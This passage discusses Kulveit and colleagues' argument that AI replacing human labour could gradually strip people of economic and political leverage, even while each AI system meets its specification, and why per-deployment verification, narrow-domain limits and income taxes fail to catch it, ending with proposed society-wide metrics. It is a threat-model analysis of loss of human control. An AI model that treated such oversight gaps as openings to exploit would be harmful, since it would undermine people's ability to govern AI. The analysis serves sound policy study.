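Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that economies and governments need people. In the United States, wages make up about 60% of national income and consumer spending about 70%, so companies have to produce much of what people want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence protects people at least as much as voting does. If AI does the work, governments and companies have less reason to care what people want. They compare this to states that rely on oil revenue,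 which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

The obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, people would depend on the government for their living, while the government would no longer depend on their taxes. Companies that grew rich from AI could also use their money to influence the laws meant to control them.

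Kulveit and colleagues point out that all this can happen while each AI system follows its own specification. Suppose wages are 60% of a country's income, and each new deployment of verified AI moves 0.02 percentage points from wages to the owners of AI. No reasonable safety limit would block a deployment for that, but after 1,000 deployments, wages would be down to 40% of income. A general limit on added harm would not prevent this either, because each verifier looks only at the tiny difference that one more deployment makes.

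Restricting AI to narrow domains helps only a little. Excluding chatbots would reduce AI's influence on culture, one of the three systems Kulveit and colleagues examine. But managing grids, supply chains and clinical trials is skilled human work, and Ammann's programme aims to let AI do such work without a person overseeing every step. Verification could speed up the replacement of workers by giving companies proof that the AI is safe.

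*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption matters because the dependence on people disappears only if AI can replace nearly all of them. If progress stalled while companies and armies still needed large numbers of people, those people would keep much of their bargaining power. Progress has not stalled so far, but the scenario also requires voters and governments to fail to respond for many years, which is harder to predict than technical progress.

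Since no check on a single deployment would detect the change, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring it across society. Statisticians could track AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. A regulator could then stop approving new deployments once a measure passed an agreed limit. But the regulator would have to reject a company whose plans were no more harmful than those it had already approved, and whose competitors were already using AI.
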